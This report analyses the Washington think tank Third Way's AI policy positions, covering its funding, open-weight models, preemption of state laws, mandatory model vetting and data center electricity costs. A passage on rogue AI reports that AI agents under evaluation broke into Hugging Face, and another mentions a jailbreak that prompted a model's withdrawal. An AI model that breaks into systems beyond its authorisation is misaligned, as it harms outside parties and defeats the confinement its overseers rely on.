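# Third Way and its positions on AI policy

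## What Third Way is and who does its AI work

Third Way is a center-left think tank and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that writes policy proposals and political advice for moderate Democrats. For most of its history it worked on subjects such as health care, trade and nuclear power. Since 2025 it has also published a program on artificial intelligence for Democratic lawmakers, along with memos and statements on who should regulate AI, who should pay for the electricity it uses, and what to do for workers who lose their jobs to it. It shares its name with the "third way" politics of Bill Clinton and Tony Blair in the 1990s and has roots in Clinton's administration, but in this report the name refers only to the Washington group.

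Jonathan Cowan, Matt Bennett, Jim Kessler and Nancy Hale founded Third Way in 2005. Cowan, its president, had been chief of staff at Clinton's housing department and had led Americans for Gun Safety from 2000. That group pushed for background checks at gun shows, using arguments meant to appeal to gun owners too. The founders folded it into Third Way after the Democrats lost the 2004 election. Kessler had worked for Senator Charles Schumer and, according to his Third Way staff biography, *Jim Kessler* (2023), had wanted for more than a decade to start an organization for "a vital and daring center."

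Third Way still uses the method of its gun campaign. It looks for positions that swing voters will accept and then urges Democrats to adopt them, partly by arguing that they win elections. On its *About* page, the group describes its ideas as ones that deliver for working Americans and "can win the moderate middle to build power." It therefore judges a policy by both whether it would work and whether voters would support it, but doesn't always make clear in its AI memos which test it is applying. Polls can support a claim that voters would back a wage program or a safety rule, but they can't show that it would work.

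### Legal form and money

Third Way is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit under the tax code. Such a group may lobby Congress without limit, and it may spend money on elections as long as that isn't its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction. The Third Way Institute, its research affiliate, is a 501(c)(3) charity. Donors to the Institute can deduct their gifts, but the Institute may do only limited lobbying and may not back or oppose candidates. A charity may make grants to a 501(c)(4) if the recipient spends them on charitable purposes such as research and education.

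Third Way uses the latitude its status gives it to take part in the Democratic Party's internal fights as well as comment on them. According to InfluenceWatch's *Third Way*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, the group set up Shield PAC, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). In August 2026, Third Way launched a $15 million effort to defeat candidates aligned with the Democratic Socialists of America.

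The latest figures come from tax filings for 2024, which the news organization ProPublica reproduces in ProPublica's *Third Way* and ProPublica's *Third Way Institute*.

| 2024 | Third Way | Third Way Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Tax status | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) |
| Donors can deduct gifts | No | Yes |
| Revenue | $31.7 million | $19.3 million |
| Expenses | $24.5 million | $22.3 million |
| Executive pay and other salaries | $9.7 million | $0.2 million |

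Adding the two revenue figures would count much of the money twice. The Institute has almost no payroll, and its only grant in 2024 was $21.9 million to its parent, Third Way, according to Grantable's *Third Way Institute*, a profile the grant database compiled from tax filings. Excluding that transfer, the two organizations took in roughly $29 million from outside sources in 2024. Grantable's *Third Way* puts the Institute's grants to Third Way at $84.3 million for 2020 to 2024, about two-thirds of the contributions Third Way reported in those years. Third Way's dependence on the Institute was clearest in 2018, when the Institute spent only about $211,000 and Third Way's revenue fell from $11.7 million to $3.3 million before recovering the next year.

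The sources of most of the $29 million are not public. Neither kind of nonprofit has to publish its donors' names, and the filings that ProPublica reproduces don't contain them. Foundations and other nonprofits do have to list the grants they make, so outsiders can trace that part of the money. Granted AI's *Third Way Institute*, from another grant database, lists $17 million in foundation grants to the Institute from 24 funders. Even if all of it arrived between 2020 and 2024, it would cover less than a quarter of the $76.6 million in contributions that the Institute reported for those years. For Third Way, the grant records don't identify who gave some $35 million of the five-year total. Individuals and companies, which don't file such records, probably gave most of that.

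Google voluntarily publishes a yearly list of the politically active groups that get "the most substantial contributions" from its US policy team. The 2025 edition, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes Third Way but gives no amounts. (The "Third Way Foundation" on the same list is a different organization.) Meta names Third Way among the outside groups it worked with in 2025 and adds that it sometimes supports such groups' events, but it doesn't say whether it paid Third Way anything. The filings don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or any other AI developer contributes.

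The traceable energy money comes from philanthropy. Two arms of Breakthrough Energy, the clean-energy network started by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, gave Third Way about $2.5 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, gave $250,000 in five yearly grants.

The finance industry's role is harder to determine. Third Way's board of trustees includes David Coulter, who once ran BankAmerica, and William Daley, a former JPMorgan Chase executive who was also Barack Obama's chief of staff. Critics have long called it a bankers' board. The filings show that trustees are unpaid, but they don't show how much any of them donates.

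Google, which supports Third Way, has a direct stake in whether one federal law replaces fifty state laws, and in what data centers pay for power. But its list of groups it supports also includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, the Center for American Progress and the Federalist Society, which agree on very little. Google's support is a reason to check Third Way's arguments about AI companies with some care, but it doesn't refute them. Without amounts, outsiders can't tell whether Google is a major or minor donor.

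### The complaint from the left

Progressives often conflate two complaints about Third Way. The first is about the content of its advice. After Donald Trump's victory in 2024, Third Way gathered Democratic consultants, staffers and officials in Virginia for what it called a "Comeback Retreat" and circulated the takeaways. In *Third Way and Its Regressive Politics Should Have No Place*, Rosenthal replied that the group's prescriptions for the party "sound a lot like the Republican Party."

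The other complaint is about money. David Sirota, a commentator who worked on Bernie Sanders's campaign, suggested that Third Way fought an expansion of Social Security because its own trustees would have paid more tax. In 2019 the Intercept reported that PhRMA, the drug makers' lobby, was funding Third Way while the group campaigned against Medicare for All, the plan for a single public health insurer. In both cases the group's position matches the interests of its trustees or donors, but that doesn't prove that one produced the other, since drug makers have good reason to fund people who already agree with them.

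Third Way's answer deals mainly with the first complaint, that it has no convictions. The group writes on its website that its work "is not about splitting the difference" but about a reform-minded politics with its own values that can win power and then change policy. That is a fair reply to the first complaint, but it doesn't address the second. The simplest way to do that would be to publish a list of donors with amounts, which the law doesn't require and the filings don't include.

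### How the AI work began

Third Way's AI program grew, unplanned, out of its cybersecurity work. Mike Sexton joined in 2022 to work on cybersecurity and a little on privacy, and Third Way was quoting him on cybersecurity that August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His job then grew to cover AI, he said in a 2025 podcast interview with the venture capital firm Lux Capital, *Finding a Third Way on the AI singularity*. His staff page, Third Way's *Mike Sexton*, lists earlier work in security research at the Middle East Institute, where he directed the cyber program, the Qatar-America Institute, the security consultancy Chertoff Group and the Chicago Project on Security and Threats. He has a mathematics degree from the University of Chicago. TRENDS's *Mike Sexton* also lists him as a senior advisor to TRENDS US, the American arm of a research group based in Abu Dhabi.

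Third Way's staff list still included Sexton as senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence technology on November 27, 2026. The newest piece on his page that day was from May.

In the interview with Lux Capital, he argued that companies, not the government, will build the most advanced AI, a premise that underlies most of what followed. He said Democrats should therefore stop treating those companies as the problem and ask how to use their products for the public. He placed Third Way with the Democrats who judge a company by what people get from it rather than by how much power it holds, and he doubted that the left's big antitrust cases would improve competition or service. This view applies the group's older economic outlook to a new industry. Someone who thinks concentrated power is itself the harm will disagree with that outlook, whatever the specific AI proposals are.

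He also acknowledged that AI was a low priority at Third Way at the time. He was about to publish a memo suggesting that the singularity, the point at which AI irreversibly transforms society, might already have passed. He expected the memo to miss the front page of Third Way's website because the budget and immigration would take priority.

AI became a higher priority for Third Way that summer. On July 23, 2025, the day Trump released his AI Action Plan, Third Way published an AI agenda for Democrats, which it gave first to the news site Semafor. Sexton told Semafor that many people thought congressional Democrats lacked a good sense of what their party wanted on AI (Jones, 2025, *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*).

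By November 2025 Third Way also had a director of technology policy, Ruth Whittaker, who testified to Congress that month. Her job, according to Third Way's profile *Ruth Whittaker*, is to lead "the effort to develop a pro-innovation agenda" with protections against harm and misuse. She is the only one of the two advisers who has worked for the technology industry or for prosecutors. She came from Chamber of Progress, a center-left trade group for technology companies, where she handled policy on gig work, delivery, self-driving cars and telemedicine. Google funds that group too. Before that she spent four years as a paralegal in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, working on criminal investigations, after a job with the Illinois State Senate.

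Whittaker is open to some regulation. In *The Future of Tech*, she complains that the United States still has no comprehensive privacy standard or modern rules for how online services treat children, despite years of talk in Congress.

Technology is now one of eight program areas at Third Way, alongside climate and energy, the economy, education, foreign policy, health care, politics and social policy. An older list had seven areas, with national security instead of foreign policy and no technology. Third Way's *Foreign Policy* page describes a multi-year project to define a centrist role for the United States abroad. The division between foreign policy and technology matters a little for AI, because much of Third Way's case rests on competition with China, and its technology staff make that case. The programs aren't clearly separated, though, and Sexton's page still lists him in the economics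 program.

These two are among the 114 people, including visiting fellows, shown on Third Way's website. Other teams did the rest of the AI work. Gabe Horwitz, who runs the economic program, and Zach Moller wrote the 2026 memo on jobs. The energy program covered the electricity used by data centers, which are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and run other online services. Its staff includes Shane Londagin, who works on the power grid, permits for clean energy, and the overlap between new technologies and energy policy, according to *Shane Londagin*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

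Most of what these teams publish on AI is short. Third Way lists both the 2025 agenda and the jobs memo as eight-minute reads. These briefs give busy legislators and their aides a recommendation and the reasons for it, but seldom have room for a model, a cost estimate or an answer to the best counterargument.

### The main publications, and three terms

- **Early 2025:** a memo by Sexton on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a national security goal. It came out just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that startled Washington.
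- **July 23, 2025:** Third Way's *An AI Agenda for a New Era* (2025), the program for Democrats under the headings advance, protect and implement.
- **November 18, 2025:** Whittaker (2025), in *Testimony of Ruth Whittaker, Director of Technology Policy, for the US Congress*, on small businesses, science and frontier technologies.
- **March 20, 2026:** Third Way's *Statement on the White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Whittaker calls the plan "heavy on rhetoric but light on real solutions."
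- **April 30, 2026:** Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, on workers whose jobs AI may eliminate.
- **May 15, 2026:** Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, on how a law should define the most capable systems.
- **2026:** the energy program's memo on data centers and electricity prices.

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt broadly or narrowly, and it can set either a minimum that states may exceed or a uniform rule that they must follow. Two people who both favor preemption may therefore want quite different laws.

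A *moratorium* is a temporary ban, and arguments about AI involve two largely unrelated ones. A *moratorium on state AI laws* would stop states from passing or enforcing their own AI rules for a set period, whether or not Congress had passed rules to replace them. A *moratorium on building data centers* would stop construction, and a county or state can impose one without Congress.

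## Competition with China and one federal standard for AI

Sexton built the July 2025 agenda around two camps he wants lawmakers to avoid. The "doomers" think advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who would shut down the data centers that train AI and has suggested airstrikes on rogue training sites. The "accelerationists" want AI developed as fast as possible. Sexton's example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has called delaying life-saving AI through regulation "a form of murder."

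Much of the argument over AI rules is among people whose positions fall between these two camps. A legislator can want companies to test a model before releasing it without supporting airstrikes. Sexton is closer to the accelerationists. He rejects their faith that technology will help society without any rules, but he accepts their view that technological progress naturally speeds up, which Third Way calls "hard to dispute."

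Under *Advance*, Third Way wants more federal research money, easier immigration for skilled AI workers, an end to Trump's tariffs on technology components, land and power for data centers, and a push to sell American AI abroad. It opposes legal limits on open-source AI and licensing regimes "that would entrench an incumbent advantage." *Protect* covers crimes such as deepfake pornography and includes a right to contest AI decisions where bias could undermine civil rights, as in lending. It also includes more resources for the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST to counter "rogue AI threats to critical infrastructure." In one line, Third Way calls for standardized federal regulation. The *Implement* proposals would put AI to public use, with tutors in schools, new medical therapies, robots for sanitation and construction, and AI-enabled weapons. None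 of the proposals includes a cost estimate.

### The argument from China

Sexton's case against slowing AI down is short:

1. AI will keep advancing whatever the United States does.
2. Its course would be worse under Chinese leadership.
3. Regulating AI in order to slow it is therefore "a fool's errand."

The conclusion assumes that American rules would slow American companies enough to give China the lead, which Sexton doesn't establish. His evidence comes from Europe, where he writes that the European Union's AI Act has stifled the industry. His one example is Meta's decision not to release a Llama model there. That shows a company may withhold a product from a market whose rules it dislikes, but it is little evidence of how a safety rule would affect companies in their home market.

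China would certainly keep developing AI without the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports Sexton on this point, judging that American controls on chips and hardware won't by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. China's pace is less clear. In his April 16, 2026 testimony, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind the American ones. Chinese labs, especially startups, were short of computing power because of export controls and limited capital. Sexton leaves chip controls out of the agenda, although they affect how quickly China could take over a lead the United States gave up.

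Six months before the agenda, Third Way had also described Chinese AI as strongest at improving on Western breakthroughs. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have fewer breakthroughs to work from. They could still close the existing gap, so the United States couldn't pause for long without losing its lead. But Sexton's argument doesn't distinguish between a pause of several years and a delay of a few weeks for safety testing.

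The two countries also may not be racing toward the same goal. Sexton writes of AI evolving into artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could exceed human intellect in new domains. Chan testified that AGI isn't the goal of Chinese policymakers, whose national programs concentrate on putting AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government services. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise says China competes "on a different axis," by spreading cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. Chinese companies may not build what officials want, however, and Chan also noted that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for offense and defense. Still, if adoption is the main contest, Third Way's proposals for using AI in schools and hospitals do more to win it than its opposition to slowing development.

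Whittaker gave fuller reasons for fearing Chinese leadership in her memo of November 14, 2025, which poses five questions for Democrats. If Chinese products came to dominate, she argued, the United States would lose a large economic opportunity and its consumers would be subject to Chinese principles on privacy. The Chinese government would also gain sensitive data from users who had no control over it. Her warning about data applies to an app that sends every question to a server in China, but much less to an open-weight model, which an American company can run on its own computers without sending anything to the developer.

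In the same memo she added that the race "cannot become a race to the bottom" on consumer protection, jobs and environmental standards. She criticized the Republicans' "light touch" plan for shielding developers from scrutiny, and asked for a framework that would show consumers and regulators how companies develop their systems and what guardrails they use. This limits the argument from China, though she doesn't say which should take priority when a safeguard slows American companies down. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) warns more bluntly that companies find the argument useful for defeating regulation and hope it will also win them bailouts and energy subsidies.

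### Open-weight models

Third Way's January 2025 report on open-weight models, *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, is its most detailed work on Chinese AI. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The report calls open-weight models "open-source," deliberately setting aside a stricter definition that would also require developers to publish their training data. Its argument rests on two analogies.

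Third Way compares open AI models to encryption. In 1977 the US government released a standard method of scrambling data for public use. Cryptographers trust published methods more than secret ones because experts have tried to break them and failed. Police and spies disliked losing access to private messages but adapted, and Third Way expects the government to adapt to open models too. It grants that criminals and foreign spies will use these models. It describes the benefits of openness as real but diffuse, and the worst risks as "tangible but mostly hypothetical."

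The comparison with encryption fails in an important way, because a good cipher mainly protects the people who use it, while a capable model can be used against people who have never touched it. Publishing a model also reveals less than publishing a cipher. Third Way concedes that experts can explain an encryption program's code, whereas a language model's billions of parameters are "nearly inscrutable." Just Security summarizes the case of opponents of open weights, who fear that a model's safeguards disappear once its weights are public. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, which defends openness, accepts the complaint about missing guardrails as fair but argues that guardrails on closed models can stop defenders from using them to find and patch security holes. That is a good reason to want some open models, but it doesn't show that every model is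 safe to publish.

The other analogy is Android, the phone software that Google made open and that 3.9 billion people now use. Because Android was open, phone makers around the world built on it, and almost every smartphone now runs an American operating system. Third Way hoped that Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma could play a similar role in AI, since developers would rather build on Llama than start from scratch, but it warned that AI might not follow the same path.

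According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*, Alibaba's Qwen family became the world's most widely adopted open models in January 2026, and 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. In June the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which R Street Institute's *Model Panic* places within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. By August Kimi K3 led the Chinese models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), which says these models have sophisticated coding abilities and lack guardrails.

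These figures support Third Way's worry about Chinese open models, but they also weaken the Android theory behind it. Llama had a head start and a large following, but developers left it once better or cheaper models appeared. They could leave Qwen for the same reasons, so a Chinese lead in open models may be less permanent than Third Way feared. Beijing may even give up some of that lead. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that China is considering tighter controls on exporting its most advanced models. Hsu, in *China's AI Has Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, writes that officials have reportedly met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about the controls.

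Third Way wants the best open models to be American, but its report proposes no funding, purchasing or research program to produce them. The July agenda adds only opposition to legal limits and general support for research. Hsu goes further, calling for the United States and its allies to build and deploy open-weight models at scale. CNAS wants the government to gather evidence about the risks of Chinese models, rather than ban or ignore them, while acting directly to weaken China's AI developers.

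### Rogue AI and the turn toward vetting

Sexton's request for resources against rogue AI looked more speculative in July 2025 than it does now. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which Third Way's report on open models calls the top site for finding them. The incident supports the request, because government needs people who can trace such an attack and help the victim. The agenda also asked Congress to reverse job cuts at CISA.

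Investigators and responders mostly act after the damage is done, though. The break-in is also evidence against Sexton's advice not to rely mainly on constraining development to manage risk, because the agents did the harm while still being tested. Requiring a license to release a model would have come too late. Requiring one to develop it, with conditions on how a company confines and monitors its agents, might have helped if inspectors had been competent to check compliance.

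By then Third Way was already moving away from its 2025 position. On June 2, 2026, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Third Way Statement on Trump's Executive Order on AI Security* that the government needs the power to keep unacceptably dangerous models from the public. Ten days later, the government kept Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 from the public without the kind of law she was asking for. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a letter from the Commerce Department's export control bureau took the model offline within days of its release. A reported jailbreak, or way around the model's guardrails, and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive apparently prompted the order.

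Sexton (2026) used the episode in *Check Before Launch* to argue for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models. He pointed out that the government had acted without a systematic evaluation, had left OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 alone, and had later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. The White House could already veto a release, and a law would require it to base that decision on evidence. Under his plan, a company couldn't release a model that failed the review.

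This is close to the licensing that the agenda opposed. Sexton can say that he objected only to licensing that protects incumbents, and he does require that vetting not deter competition. But a review costs a small company proportionally more than it costs OpenAI or Google. Reviews also take time, even though Sexton writes that the goal isn't to slow AI. He worries about agencies that take years to act when developers release new models every few months. Chan estimates that China is several months behind, so competition with China is a reason to keep reviews quick but no longer a reason to do without them.

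The memo doesn't discuss open-weight models, for which its plan would work least well. Sexton wants regulators to give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to a model, to keep evaluating it after release, and to be able to reverse their decisions where possible. These measures don't work well once other people have copied the weights. His rule would cover any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, but a Chinese lab can post its weights abroad for Americans to download. Unless regulators can block those downloads, American open-weight developers would face a test that their Chinese competitors could avoid.

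### Federal standards before preemption

Third Way's position on state AI laws mostly concerns what should happen first. Whittaker set it out in November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to attach preemption of those laws to the annual defense bill and a draft executive order had leaked. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 that year against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

In *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws*, Whittaker (2025) agreed with Trump that AI development needs one federal standard, but objected to "bulldozing state protections without anything to replace them." She wrote that Congress should pass a comprehensive safety framework that also ends the patchwork of state laws on AI developers. The plan to put preemption in the defense bill soon failed. Reason (2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise no longer thought the bill was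 the best place for it, and that opposition from Republican senators made a separate preemption bill unlikely to get 60 votes.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order relies on pressure. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, the order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and withhold some federal broadband money from those states. Other agencies are to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. In *Statement on Trump's Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws*, Whittaker called the order an abuse of executive power. She wrote that Congress must first set safety standards, and "only then can we address the patchwork of state laws."

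Her charge that the order tries to eliminate AI safeguards describes its aim better than its immediate effect. The Cato Institute notes that states may still enforce their existing, generally applicable laws. The administration was also slow to carry out the order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that by the March 11 deadline, only the Justice Department had done its part, by setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

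Whittaker's two statements differ slightly, in a way that would matter to a state legislature. Under the November version, one bill could create federal standards and cancel state laws on the same day, before any agency had enforced the standards. "Only then," in the other statement, could mean keeping the state laws until the federal rules are working. Whittaker's example of privacy law shows why the timing matters. A national privacy bill left its House committee in 2022 with only two votes against and then stalled, while states kept passing their own rules. If AI legislation stalls the same way, Third Way's sequence at least leaves state protections in place.

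The Center for American Progress, a larger progressive think tank, is warier of the bargain. Alvarez (2025) opposed the same Republican plan in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published two days before Whittaker's November statement. Both groups opposed the plan, but Alvarez treated preemption as a danger alongside moratoriums, while Whittaker wants Congress to preempt state laws on developers once it has a replacement. The essay on Schneier on Security gives a democratic reason for siding with Alvarez. If only Washington can regulate AI, companies can still lobby there, but state representatives lose the power to act for their constituents.

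Third Way responds that developers need predictable rules. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics offers some support, arguing in a quote published by Reason that a patchwork of state laws would impose substantial costs without protecting consumers. But state laws impose fewer broad requirements than "patchwork" suggests. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the AI laws states passed that year targeted specific harms and that only 26 contained broad mandates for private companies. For the most powerful models, OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the start of "harmonized approaches," even though OpenAI is asking for a federal framework. Third Way hasn't shown how much the remaining differences between state laws cost.

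It also limits preemption to laws on AI *developers*, which would presumably spare state rules on how a landlord or employer uses AI. A law on chatbots for children is harder to classify, since it governs both a product's design and its use. LawAI would instead have Congress preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time, over years, as conflicts appear. It says the United States has always divided authority over important new technologies this way. That approach would give companies less certainty at first, but Congress wouldn't have to guess in advance which state laws will cause problems.

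### Third Way's own standards

When the White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, Third Way criticized it for "failing to outline enforceable standards, clear accountability measures, or meaningful safeguards." The framework was a set of recommendations to Congress and, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes, created no binding obligations. By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) welcomed it as the outline of a workable preemption law. It also observed that nearly everyone now agreed on "no preemption without a framework," though this agreement did not settle what the framework should contain.

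The same criticism applied to Third Way that March. In statements on state laws, Whittaker had asked for "durable, bipartisan" safety standards without naming one. The August memo goes much further. Sexton would make vetting mandatory, determine which models it covers by their amount of training and their capabilities, and have evaluators consult the intelligence agencies. He would also raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models developers voluntarily submit, from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

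Sexton leaves open who should vet models. CAISI could do it, but it sits in the same department that took Fable 5 offline, and Sexton admits that a White House could interfere again. The government could instead license private auditors, as two House drafts propose, but the companies would pay those auditors, who might then approve models without real scrutiny. Sexton also objects that neither draft requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. His own memo requires that decision but sets no level of risk at which a model fails, no deadline for the review and no penalty for a company that skips it.

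He also doesn't mention state laws, although Congress was already considering whether to preempt them. One of the House drafts would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sexton's vetting is meant to prevent catastrophes such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Third Way doesn't say in its papers whether a state with broader rules for developers would have to give all of them up in exchange for that vetting.

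## Who should pay for data centers and lost jobs

Third Way wants one national standard for AI developers but would leave many electricity decisions to the states. In *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI*, Hsie and Whittaker (2026) call a one-size-fits-all approach "impractical" because power markets vary so much and the federal government has limited authority over data centers. When the memo came out on April 1, some members of Congress were already calling for a national moratorium on building data centers, an impulse Hsie and Whittaker describe as "understandable, but misguided."

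### The case against a moratorium

Electricity bills have been rising at twice the rate of inflation. Hsie and Whittaker attribute this partly to an aging grid and natural disasters, so they argue that halting data center construction wouldn't stop the increases. They also think a halt would hold back AI and other technologies that need data centers, such as autonomous vehicles. Sagatelova (2026), in *On the Grid*, a Third Way newsletter, adds that limits on construction only ration the power the country already has.

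For a few years, though, a household may want rationing, because power plants and transmission lines take a long time to build. A moratorium could also help customers by making price increases smaller, even if it didn't stop them. Judging by Hsie and Whittaker's own figures, it might. Data centers used 2 percent of American electricity in 2010 and use 4 percent now, and analysts expect that share to double again in five years. By 2030 they could add 65 to 90 gigawatts of demand. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) At the high end, they would account for 55 percent of new demand.

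Hsie and Whittaker attribute the high figure to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, but it appears to come from the *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), in which the consultancy Grid Strategies added up the utilities' own forecasts. Egan, in the trade publication IIR News, quotes the same report's estimate that data centers are "unlikely to require much more than 65 GW through 2030." Utilities may therefore be planning for about 25 gigawatts that nobody will use. Hsie and Whittaker rightly warn that other customers could end up paying for the excess.

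However, their estimate of data centers' future share of electricity use may be too low. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, projects in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of the country's electricity by 2030. Even the low case is more than double today's 4 percent.

Hsie and Whittaker also argue that the United States must keep up with Chinese investment. They cite a projected $56 billion from the Chinese government in 2025, which Tech Wire Asia (2025) attributes to a Bank of America forecast, and $70 billion from the top private firms in 2026. But the United States is far ahead on spending. The two Chinese sums together are about a quarter of the $500 billion a year that Hsie and Whittaker expect from the largest American data center companies. BOFIT (2026), a research unit of the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium Group estimate that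 American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers last year as Chinese ones. Hsie and Whittaker's stronger argument is that other countries want the same investment. France announced a €109 billion data center project with the United Arab Emirates, and a company that can't build in Virginia may build abroad.

In place of a moratorium, they want Washington to speed up permits and grid connections, help finance transmission lines, and allow every kind of power plant that can compete on cost. For data centers specifically, they offer four principles:

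1. Data centers should strengthen the grid, for instance by bringing their own power supply or using less when supplies are tight.
2. They should pay their fair share of the poles, wires and transformers that serve them, including the added strain on existing equipment.
3. They should disclose where they plan to build, how much power they expect to use and how quickly their demand will grow.
4. Governments should review the rules regularly as the industry changes, and should exempt projects already in development.

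That exemption could undercut the promise of a fair share. Many of the data centers that will open by 2030 are already in development, and their demand worries customers now.

### How Ohio charges data centers

Hsie and Whittaker give Ohio as their first example of a state managing the problem. On July 9, 2025, PUCO (2025), the state's utility regulator, ordered the utility AEP Ohio to create separate rates for data centers. The rule applies only in AEP Ohio's territory, which has 1.5 million customers.

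Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a new data center with a load above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. If it reserves 100 megawatts and uses 60, it pays as if it had used 85. The 12 years include four years for the data center to build up to its full load. Owners must also show they can pay, and they owe a fee if they leave early. Existing data centers keep their old terms unless they expand enough to cross the threshold.

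The minimum charge discourages companies from reserving power they may never need. AEP Ohio had received inquiries for more than 30,000 megawatts in central Ohio, but projected only about 5,000 megawatts of data center demand there by 2030. If the utility built for customers who never came, its other customers would have to cover the cost.

Ohio's experience also complicates Third Way's case against moratoriums. In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing new agreements with data centers in central Ohio to study the effect on its grid. PUCO ordered it to lift that pause in the same decision that created the new charges. One utility's regional pause is far smaller than a national ban on construction, but it delayed new projects until the state had a rule that covered them.

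The data center industry objected that regulators shouldn't single out one kind of customer. Ohio's manufacturers opposed the rule too, and their energy group signed a rival settlement with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that the regulator offered no analysis showing that the minimum charge protects other customers. Its expert witness had testified that the rule could add several billion dollars to customers' costs. The state's consumer advocate, which represents households, sided with AEP Ohio.

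Even if the rule works as intended, it mainly covers the cost of delivering power. Data centers can also raise the price of the power itself by competing for a limited supply. A 2026 PUCO order has since addressed part of this problem by requiring data centers that return to AEP Ohio's default service to give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the electricity the utility buys for them. But data centers that buy from other suppliers can still bid up regional prices. Only more supply or less demand can prevent that, so Third Way's proposals on permits and grid connections matter as much as its principle about fair shares.

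### What voters think of a ban

A month before the electricity memo, Third Way and the polling firm Impact Research surveyed 1,000 registered voters online, from February 27 to March 3, 2026. *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* (Becker and Sagatelova 2026) reports that only 30 percent of respondents had a favorable view of data centers and 70 percent worried that data centers would raise their utility bills.

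The pollsters asked about 17 proposals for lowering electricity costs. Making technology companies pay more for their power tied for third in perceived effectiveness, and banning new data centers came 15th. Asked directly, 61 percent of respondents said charging the companies would reduce prices for working families, while 48 percent said a temporary ban would lower prices.

Becker and Sagatelova conclude that support for a national moratorium "doesn't extend far beyond the Beltway." Their poll results don't show this, because they asked voters what would lower prices and reported no question on whether voters would support a ban. A voter might want a ban because of water use, noise or a dislike of AI without expecting a smaller bill, or might expect a smaller bill but think a ban would eliminate too many jobs. And the 48 percent who believe a moratorium would lower prices are a large share,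 even if they rank other policies higher.

The poll's other main finding also depends on wording. Voters split almost evenly on new data centers, with 43 percent in favor and 41 percent opposed, but the favorable answer included clear rules to reimburse communities for water and electricity. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2 to 18 survey that asked about AI data centers in people's local area without that condition, and found 71 percent opposed and barely a quarter in favor.

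In May, Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked 4,118 registered voters directly about a national moratorium. A majority supported it, with Democrats in favor by 66 to 19 percent and Republicans by 55 to 28. Axios (2026) reported in July that nearly half of respondents in a poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, supported a temporary construction ban, while 16 percent opposed it.

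Opinion had probably changed since Third Way's poll. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28 percent of Americans in January to half in October. The levels differ because the polls asked different questions. Becker told Acharya and Portuondo (2026), in *Centrist group*, that this was a "mushy moment where public opinion can be shaped." She was right that views weren't settled, and they then moved against data centers.

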